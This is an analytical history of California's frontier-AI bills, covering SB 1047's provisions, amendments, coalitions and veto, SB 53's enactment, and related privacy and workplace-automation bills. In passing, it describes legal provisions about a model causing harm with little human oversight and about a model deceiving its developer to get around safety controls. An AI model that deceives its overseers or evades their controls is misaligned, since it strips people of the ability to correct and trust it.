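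The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. The bill defines a "computing cluster" as machines that can together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold at its theoretical maximum speed, and considerably longer in practice. According to 80,000 Hours, no existing model met the requirements in August 2024.

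Another developer who fine-tuned a covered model, or adjusted it with further training, became responsible for the new version if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Supporters said the original developer remained responsible below those thresholds, but the final text does not quite establish this. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies that stay under the computing limit but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out all the cheaper copies, which were the ones that worried people most. This looks like a drafting error.

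The bill was aimed at "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

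1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the results, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
3. It could not release the model at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
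4. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor annually.

The bill also protected employees who reported violations, and it made operators of large clusters check who their customers were.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, described its main effect as making developers publish a safety plan of their own choosing and abide by it. That is a fair summary of the paperwork, but it omits the ban in step 3. A company could have followed its plan perfectly and still have broken the law if a court found the plan inadequate. The bill required courts to consider the plan's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies, but none of these factors was decisive.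 Calvin answered that companies already owed the public "reasonable care" under ordinary negligence law, and that software had no special exemption.

Only the attorney general could enforce these duties. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, which companies had fought harder than any other provision in the privacy bills, but it left victims' existing rights in place.

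### What Wiener gave up

In April 2024 the bill was considerably stricter. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) differs from the final one in most of its important parts:

| | April 2024 | Bill sent to Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
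| Safety claims | Certified under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Penalties | 10% of development costs, excluding labor, for a first violation | 10% of computing costs, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, to review companies' certificates and issue standards | Nine-member board, to approve an agency's regulations |
| Audits | As appropriate | Annual and independent |
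| Prices for models and computing | Public and uniform | No rule |
| CalCompute | The state creates it | A consortium plans it, if the Legislature provides the money |

Wiener added the $100 million minimum in June to reassure startups. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold based only on the number of operations would gradually have covered smaller companies. Many startup investors continued to oppose the bill.

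The August changes were mostly a response to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Calvin said the company had been neutral, though many people took the letter as opposition. Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division, among other things, because it doubted that California could find the money and technical staff for a new regulator. KQED reported that Wiener removed the division and the provision allowing lawsuits before any harm had occurred. The division would probably have been at risk anyway, because California had a large budget deficit and, according to Calvin, Wiener also needed to cut the bill's costs to get it through the Appropriations Committee. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records new versions on August 19 and August 22.

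Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* cites this statement among the reasons to back the bill. The statement was useful to Wiener, but it was not a formal endorsement. The bill kept its identity checks on cloud customers. According to the documentary maker's notes, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, disliked these checks, and Anthropic was caught between Amazon and employees who wanted to support the bill.

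No other large opponent changed sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the weaker bill. Calvin said on August 19 that the opposition had seemed to grow louder as the bill was weakened. He thought many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping any regulation of AI models before it spread to other states. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who favored regulation, complained that the bill had been watered down.

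Economic Security California Action lost more than the other two sponsors but kept supporting the bill. The final text no longer had the pricing rule, so its numbering skips from section 22604 to section 22606, and CalCompute had become a plan without funding.

### Allies and opponents

In April the Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters, including the sponsors, and nine opponents. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups and small startups. The committee's summary referred to "labor organizations", but the only union listed was a council of iron workers. The nine opponents were all business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, and together represented a large part of the state's economy.

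By September both sides were much bigger:

| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | xAI, through Musk; Anthropic, cautiously | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Startups and investors | Imbue, Notion, Magic | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ron Conway |
| Academics | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig | Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun (also of Meta) |
| Unions | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions | |
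| Actors and directors | Mark Hamill, J.J. Abrams, Mark Ruffalo | |
| Members of Congress | | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna |

More than 125 people in the entertainment business signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). More than 120 employees of leading AI companies did the same, by the sponsors' count. Ball suspected that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and would have backed anything that hurt AI. SAG-AFTRA's main concern was certainly with companies copying its members' voices and faces, which SB 1047 did not address, though some of its members had a longer-standing interest in AI safety.

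Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that it would entrench the largest developers, though most of those developers opposed it. Other business groups wanted national rules instead of a different set in each state. OpenAI said the bill would push talent out of California.

The most substantial objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, for anyone to download and modify. After that, a developer cannot take the model back or supervise what others do with it. Even the documentary maker, who was sympathetic to the bill, accepted that its liability rules would discourage Meta from publishing the weights of its Llama models. Supporters thought that was reasonable if a model was dangerous enough to help kill large numbers of people. The shutdown requirement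 covered only copies that the developer still controlled, so Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI", was wrong to write in Fortune that it would wreck open-source AI. Claims that startup founders would go to prison had little more basis, since the perjury clause had applied only to deliberate lies about very large models and was gone by late August.

Congressional Democrats, as well as trade groups, opposed the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) covered their campaign, and an opinion article in The Guardian described a letter in which eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto it. Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill informed" and cited Li. Federal politicians rarely comment on state bills, and the documentary maker found no earlier case of Pelosi opposing a Democrat from her own district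 in this way.

Supporters suggested that opponents of the bill had private motives. Li's startup had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill, and her article did not mention it. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Pelosi owned Nvidia stock, and people expected her daughter Christine to compete with Wiener for her seat in Congress. All of this is circumstantial. The letter's main argument was that Congress should set the rules for AI, and many members of Congress would say the same about almost any industry. Calvin replied that Congress had stalled on privacy too, and that California had acted without it.

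### Money and access

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum covered dozens of other subjects as well as SB 1047, so it is an upper limit on what the two companies spent on the bill in those months. It excludes August and September, the busiest part of the fight. Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for the bill's three sponsors.

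Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, funded the Center for AI Safety. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Part of the movement is preoccupied with AI risk. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things."

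The two sides differed more in their connections than in their budgets. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. The sponsors' best effort in September was getting more than 4,000 people to call the governor's office.

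### The polls

In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, Californians supported SB 1047 by 59% to 20%. Opponents said the questions were slanted and released their own poll, which supporters thought was much more slanted. The Astral Codex Ten post parodies the opponents' question as asking about a horrible bill that would devastate innovation and create a giant bureaucracy.

To settle the argument, the institute and Ball wrote a new question that presented each side's arguments in random order. 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it. When asked whose arguments they agreed with more, 54% of respondents chose the supporters' and 28% the opponents'.

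The lead was 39 points with the institute's earlier wording and 37 points after the wording changed, so the earlier wording had made little difference. The sponsors also publicized a figure of 77% among California voters, and Fortune reported a national YouGov poll close to 80%. The question that a critic helped write deserves more trust than either result.

Even that result reflects reactions to a short description of a bill most people had never thought about. Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, conceded that voters did not care much about it. A governor could reasonably expect few of the 62% to hold a veto against him.

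### The floor votes

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate, first passage | 32 | 1 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

These totals appear in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and FastDemocracy lists the same 48 Assembly votes in favor. Two releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give 49–15 and 29–9. The releases came out right after the votes, and a few members probably added or changed their votes afterward.

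Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even as it was weakened. Over those months, it went from an obscure proposal to a national controversy. In the Assembly, Buffy Wicks, author of the children's design code, voted for it, as did two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. Even if Democrats had been willing to try to override a veto, they would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received.

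### Newsom's reasons

Newsom sounded undecided for most of September. He told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that his view depended on how persuasive the last caller had been. On September 17, after he spoke of the bill's possible "chilling effect" on the industry, the odds that he would sign it fell from 46% to 20% on the prediction market Polymarket.

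In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the size threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security". This astonished supporters, who had heard for months that the bill would crush small developers and had added the $100 million minimum in response. Mowshowitz argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to get a veto, and the Astral Codex Ten post expressed doubt that anyone held the view Newsom had stated.

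They were probably right about his motives, but the objection has some merit because of a concession Wiener made to startups. The April version covered any model expected to perform as well as a very large one, whatever it cost, but the final version did not. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the threshold for operations, but the $100 million minimum could only rise with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the rules to a cheap model that proved dangerous. Developers were already learning to transfer the abilities of large models to small ones through distillation, and one commenter quoted by Mowshowitz called Newsom's point prescient for that reason.

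Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Supporters answered that people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything once it is public. Regulating uses does little to stop a terrorist, who will not comply. That seems right for the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Newsom's approach makes more sense for a hospital or an electricity company, which regulators can find and inspect.

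Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked a basis in "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and might not keep pace with it. Wiener replied that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped craft the bill and that calling it unscientific was "patently absurd." His reply appeared in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill did require companies to review their protocols and the state to update the computing threshold every year. But it regulated models that did not yet exist, so any evidence about them had to be a forecast, and Newsom did not say what evidence would have been enough.

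Wiener complained most sharply about timing, saying he would have welcomed these comments while he could still amend the bill. Newsom had vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the day before, and he said in that veto message that its backers had refused amendments he offered. He mentioned no such offer in his SB 1047 message.

Newsom agreed with the sponsors that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might need to act without Congress. He contradicted Pelosi on the last point, but she still thanked him for protecting small entrepreneurs and academia, two groups that a law covering smaller models would have reached.

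### The bills he signed instead

That season Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, by the count in Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Most dealt with harms that were already happening:

- AB 2013 required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI.
- AB 2602 and AB 1836 restricted the use of digital copies of living and dead performers.
- AB 2655, AB 2839 and AB 2355 dealt with deceptive AI content in elections and political advertising.
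- AB 3030 required health care providers to tell patients when AI had written certain messages to them.
- SB 896 called for the state to study AI threats to critical infrastructure.

AB 2013 has no size threshold, so Newsom was willing to put at least some duties on small developers. The two bills on digital copies gave actors much of what they wanted from AI legislation. SAG-AFTRA, one of SB 1047's most famous allies, still criticized the veto but had less reason to stay angry with the governor.

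On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom also announced that Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop rules for AI. The bill's supporters were unhappy to see Li, the critic whom Pelosi had cited, named first.

### Why he vetoed it

Ball blamed the bill's breadth. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he called it "sweeping" and noted that it combined liability rules, identity checks at data centers, a new auditing industry, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. He thought that only the liability rules had received much public debate and that the other parts might have done better as separate bills. CalChamber (2024) said the bill would have stifled innovation, although it agreed that AI safety rules were important. Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, the following year, which suggests that he did not object to every law on frontier models.

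The claim that the bill would do great damage to the industry is harder to accept. On the first trading day after the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about 0.5%, the same as the Nasdaq index. A prediction market had put the chance of a signature at 33%. If investors agreed with those odds and thought the law would cut a company's value by 30%, its shares should have risen by roughly 10% after the veto. A 3% cut would have produced a rise of only about 1%, too small to distinguish from a normal day's trading. The test therefore rules out a disaster for these companies but not a modest cost, and it cannot measure harm to startups with no public shares.

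Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry" in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Newsom has close ties to the industry. Google's founders were guests at his wedding, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. But he does not always side with technology companies. In the same weeks, he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from trade groups for Meta, Google and Amazon. The industry's opposition to SB 1047 was unusual because prominent Democrats and famous academics also opposed the bill.

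Pelosi and the House Democrats probably mattered because they made a veto much easier for Newsom to defend within his own party. As a governor with national ambitions, he also had little to gain by quarreling with Pelosi five weeks before a presidential election. The Assembly had passed the bill despite the House Democrats' opposition, and Newsom did not adopt their main argument.

Mowshowitz listed those ambitions among the likely causes of the veto, and Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. The evidence for both claims is thin. Newsom had to decide by the next day anyway, and the polls, taken at face value, favored signing.

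These explanations are fairly compatible. The industry and senior Democrats gave Newsom reasons to refuse the bill, he could cite its breadth in his written objections, and hardly anyone could punish him for a veto. Unlike in 2018, there was no pending ballot initiative, so a veto left AI companies with the rules they already had.

The sponsors do not seem to have seriously considered a ballot measure. None of their statements on the veto mentions one, and they promised only to keep working for a strong AI safety law. Commenters on Mowshowitz's LessWrong post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* did debate the idea, and one predicted that a measure would pass by a large margin. Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had both spoken well of the bill, and either could have paid for a petition like Mactaggart's. But Wiener introduced SB 1047 less than five months before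 the deadline to qualify for the 2024 ballot, and until August its sponsors had been winning in the Legislature. No AI regulation had ever gone before California's voters. According to Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*, the first proposals to do so were five initiatives filed for 2026.

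## 2024 to 2025: Vetoed bills that came back, including SB 53

In 2025 Governor Newsom signed successors to two technology bills he had vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, and AB 566, on privacy settings in web browsers, replaced AB 3048. That autumn he vetoed SB 7, a bill from the state's labor federation on software used to discipline and fire workers. He signed a revised version in 2026.

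### The governor's working group

After the veto of SB 1047, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom, echoing his veto message, asked the group for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on June 17, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

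*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called its approach "trust but verify". It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. AI developers also know more about the risks of their products than anyone outside the companies, so the group behind the report wanted them to disclose more of what they know. The group also found that evidence of models helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown since its March draft, even though Li, one of its leaders, had been among SB 1047's most prominent critics.

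The report endorsed no bill, but Wiener was already carrying SB 53, which until that summer mainly protected whistleblowers and revived the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. On July 9 he announced amendments that would require the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025) pointed out in a statement that day that Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The group had campaigned against the ban.

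The sponsors presented the bill as the governor's own policy. In an August letter, Encode AI wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53". That was true of the bill's structure, but the final text departs from the group's advice in several places, as a comparison with the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows:

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 does |
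|---|---|
| Developers should disclose the risks of their models and how they reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety plan and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Independent experts should evaluate safety | Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an audit |
| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Yes, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can ignore the public's |
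| The law should protect whistleblowers even if the danger they report breaks no law | Yes, but only employees whose job is to manage these risks |
| The state should be able to update its thresholds and change what they measure | A state department makes recommendations each year, but only the Legislature can act on them |
| The law should avoid generic thresholds based on a company's size | The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue |

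The bill had followed the report more closely in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added further recommendations to the bill that summer, and it then still required independent audits starting in 2030. By September 5, Wiener had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He had also excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The committee's staff wrote that these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

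The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on September 12, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by a narrower 48–16, but its final Senate vote was almost the same as SB 53's.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for innovation as well as public safety.

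### The Center for AI Safety's part

The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode under its 2024 name, Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047, did not sponsor SB 53, and neither it nor the Center for AI Safety was among the more than 50 supporters listed in the September committee analysis. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credits a "multi-year campaign" to Wiener and the three sponsors of SB 53, without mentioning the Action Fund.

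Several people from the Center's side of the 2024 campaign worked for the new sponsors. Nathan Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode, where he was general counsel. Thomas Woodside, also formerly of the Action Fund, had co-founded the Secure AI Project with Nick Beckstead, a former policy lead at the Center. The Center no longer had a formal role, but Wiener could still draw on much of the expertise behind SB 1047.

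It is unclear why the Action Fund did not return. The dispute over Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan had given opponents an easy way to attack the fund, so a new organization may have been more useful to Wiener.

The Center for AI Safety also had some indirect influence. Committee staff quoted Hendrycks on how persuasive AI systems might manipulate the public and cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk that he had organized. But the Center does not seem to have been proud of the bill, which its *AISN #63* calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

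### What changed between the two bills

Both bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they ask different things of the companies that build them:

| | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone training such a model at a cost of over $100 million | Anyone training such a model, but with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
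| Before release | Test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety plan and follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments |
| If an unreasonable risk remains | No release | No rule |
| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Audits | Independent audits every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
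| Whistleblowers | Employees | Only employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million for each violation |
| Condition for a penalty | Actual harm or an imminent threat | A violation is enough |

The most important change is who decides whether a model is safe enough. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that a company's precautions were unreasonable, even if the company had followed its own plan. SB 53 sets no standard that a plan must meet. A large developer has to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects its models from theft and manages models that it uses only internally. If it makes a material change to the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of SB 1047, that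 it made developers publish a plan of their own choosing and abide by it, describes SB 53 much better.

Companies have an incentive to make vague promises, because detailed ones give them more ways to break the law. The main check is publicity, since researchers, journalists and customers can compare the plans and ask why one company promises less than another.

SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. The maximum is $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large under the law. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because every covered model would have cost more than $100 million in computing. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

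However, SB 53 is stricter in that the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own plan, even if nobody has been hurt. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

The late amendments left a gap in incident reporting. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only once it has caused death or injury, although the theft is most worrying before then, when a warning could still help. Developers must report one other kind of incident even if no one is injured, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's office called this disclosure requirement the first in the world.

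SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million. The new law drops SB 1047's identity checks for cloud customers and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. It adds a requirement that large developers submit confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The law keeps CalCompute, but again only as a plan that depends on funding from the Legislature.

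### Where the companies stood

Anthropic's position changed the most. It had been cautious about SB 1047, but in 2025 it publicly endorsed SB 53. In a letter to legislators supporting the bill, Anthropic contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Anthropic also argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances, but SB 53 leaves updates to the Legislature.

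The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted 60 days to fix violations and an assurance that a developer would not be responsible for models that others had substantially modified. Five other business groups, including Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill outright. The committee's list of opponents included no AI developer by name, though these associations represent many of them.

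The Chamber's coalition also objected that SB 53 exempted small companies from its main duties. It cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as proof that a small company can build a powerful model, and quoted the working group's warning on the subject. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 had been the same, and the coalition said it had also taken this position in 2024. That weakens the claim by SB 1047's supporters that hardly anyone sincerely held this view. The coalition still had an interest in raising the objection, because its members would benefit from a debate that delayed the bill.

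The title of Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) is misleading, because Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the listed supporters. OpenAI's Chris Lehane opposed California's approach, and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law put startups at a disadvantage. But nothing in the 2025 campaign resembled the fight over SB 1047, which included open letters from House Democrats and rival polls.

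### Did SB 53 pass because it asked for less?

The case for this explanation is strong. The Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch" and its enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. A company that already does what a bill requires has little reason to spend heavily fighting it.

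Newsom's veto message supports the same conclusion, because SB 53 does little to address most of the objections he raised. It still covers only the largest models and does not distinguish between the ways people use them. It is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, since only the Legislature can change its computing threshold.

SB 53 clearly answered only one objection, that the earlier bill lacked an empirical basis, and it did so by borrowing from the governor's own experts. Newsom may have been consistent, since he had objected to applying "stringent standards" to harmless systems, and covering the wrong models matters less if companies only have to publish documents. Still, he probably cared more about how strict the rules were than about which models they covered.

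But weakening a bill did not always work, since opposition to SB 1047 had grown louder as Wiener cut it back. Unlike even the final version of SB 1047, SB 53 did not threaten a company with liability for a catastrophe or a ban on releasing its model. Newsom had also commissioned the report, so a veto in 2025 would have meant rejecting a bill based on advice he had asked for. In September, Encode AI and its allies reminded him of this in a letter that matched the bill's whistleblower rules to a recommendation in the report. They also warned against repeating the mistake of leaving social media unregulated, an argument likely to appeal to the children's groups that signed the letter.

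It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, because they came at the same time. The September amendments suggest that the report alone was not enough, since Wiener had to give up the audits even though independent evaluation was one of the report's main themes.

Companies may abandon voluntary safety plans when competition gets harder, as Anthropic's letter described. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published plan, and it makes any weakening of the plan visible. That is a real gain, though much less than the sponsors wanted. SB 53 does not require safety testing before release or set minimum standards. The Secure AI Project endorsed Tom Steyer for governor in 2026 partly because he supported making both mandatory, according to his campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*.

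New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's current version caps the first penalty at $1 million, the same as in California, so SB 53's weaker penalties probably reflect more than Newsom's preferences.

### Browser signals without the phones

Businesses had to obey browser signals that opted a person out of the sale of their data, but no law required browsers to offer such a signal. The privacy agency created by Proposition 24 sponsored AB 3048 in 2024 to add that requirement, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

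The agency returned in 2025 with AB 566, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal. According to Foley & Lardner, the main change was that the bill covers only browsers, not mobile operating systems. Newsom signed it on October 8. The inclusion of mobile operating systems was probably the obstacle in 2024, since he accepted much the same rule without them.

AB 566 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Browser makers will have to include a setting that sends the signal and explain what the signal does. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that an ordinary person must be able to find and use the setting easily. According to Covington's *California Enacts New Privacy Laws* (2025), a browser maker that includes the setting is not liable if a website ignores the signal. Consumers lose little from this provision, because the website is the one breaking the law, and browser makers have one less reason to fight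 the bill.

Consumer Reports and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported AB 566. The Senate committee received no opposition before its deadline. The agency's Maureen Mahoney says in IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal* that privacy rights are "meaningless if they're too difficult to use".

The concession was still substantial. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* notes that AB 566 applies to the browser on a phone but not to the phone itself or its other apps. Someone who turns on the signal will send it to the websites she visits, but not to a game or weather app that sells her location. AB 566 also shares a limit with the Delete Act, because it leaves the default unchanged and she has to turn the signal on herself.

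AB 566 gave up much less of its original purpose than SB 53 did. It kept the basic duty on browser makers, and its sponsor removed one kind of product from the bill rather than most of its enforcement. But the veto of AB 3048 shows that an official sponsor cannot count on the governor's signature. Unlike the technical bills that state agencies usually sponsor, AB 3048 would have affected the design of every smartphone.

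### SB 7 and the power of the unions

The strength of a sponsor did not decide which bills became law. SB 7 did not become law even though its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members and can offer Democratic politicians money, volunteers and endorsements. None of SB 53's sponsors had comparable resources.

SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), it would also have barred employers from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer traits such as religion. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

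He gave three main reasons. The bill would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on any business using even the most harmless tools. It would have stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which he considered a useful way to reward good workers. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he also thought the privacy agency's coming regulations already covered part of the subject. His complaint about harmless tools closely resembles one of his objections to SB 1047.

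Unions had a large membership, a sympathetic Legislature and a popular cause, but these were not enough to get Newsom to sign a bill that affected almost every employer in the state. The veto did not mean he had turned against unions, which won many other things from him.

### The second attempt

McNerney and the federation tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) called significantly narrower than SB 7. The new bill dropped the requirements that employers give notice before using an automated system and tell job applicants about one, and it allowed employers to use customer ratings. These changes directly addressed two of Newsom's three objections.

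SB 947 asked for less in some ways, but it also added a rule that an employer could not use an automated system's output to discipline or fire anyone unless it could corroborate that output. The bill also specified the information an employer had to give a worker who asked for her data. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that the bill undid many amendments made to SB 7. About 50 organizations opposed it, including Uber, Lyft, farmers, hospitals, cities and counties. SB 53 had only nine listed opponents, probably in part because it applied to so few companies.

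Legislators narrowed the bill further as it moved. The Senate Appropriations Committee released it from the suspense file on a 5–2 vote after limiting its restrictions on predicting workers' behavior and changing its enforcement, according to the California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026). A ban on such predictions was still prominent when the bill left the Senate, according to *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. His office's summary of the final version, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), does not mention a ban but emphasizes that workers cannot sue under the act, which only the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce.

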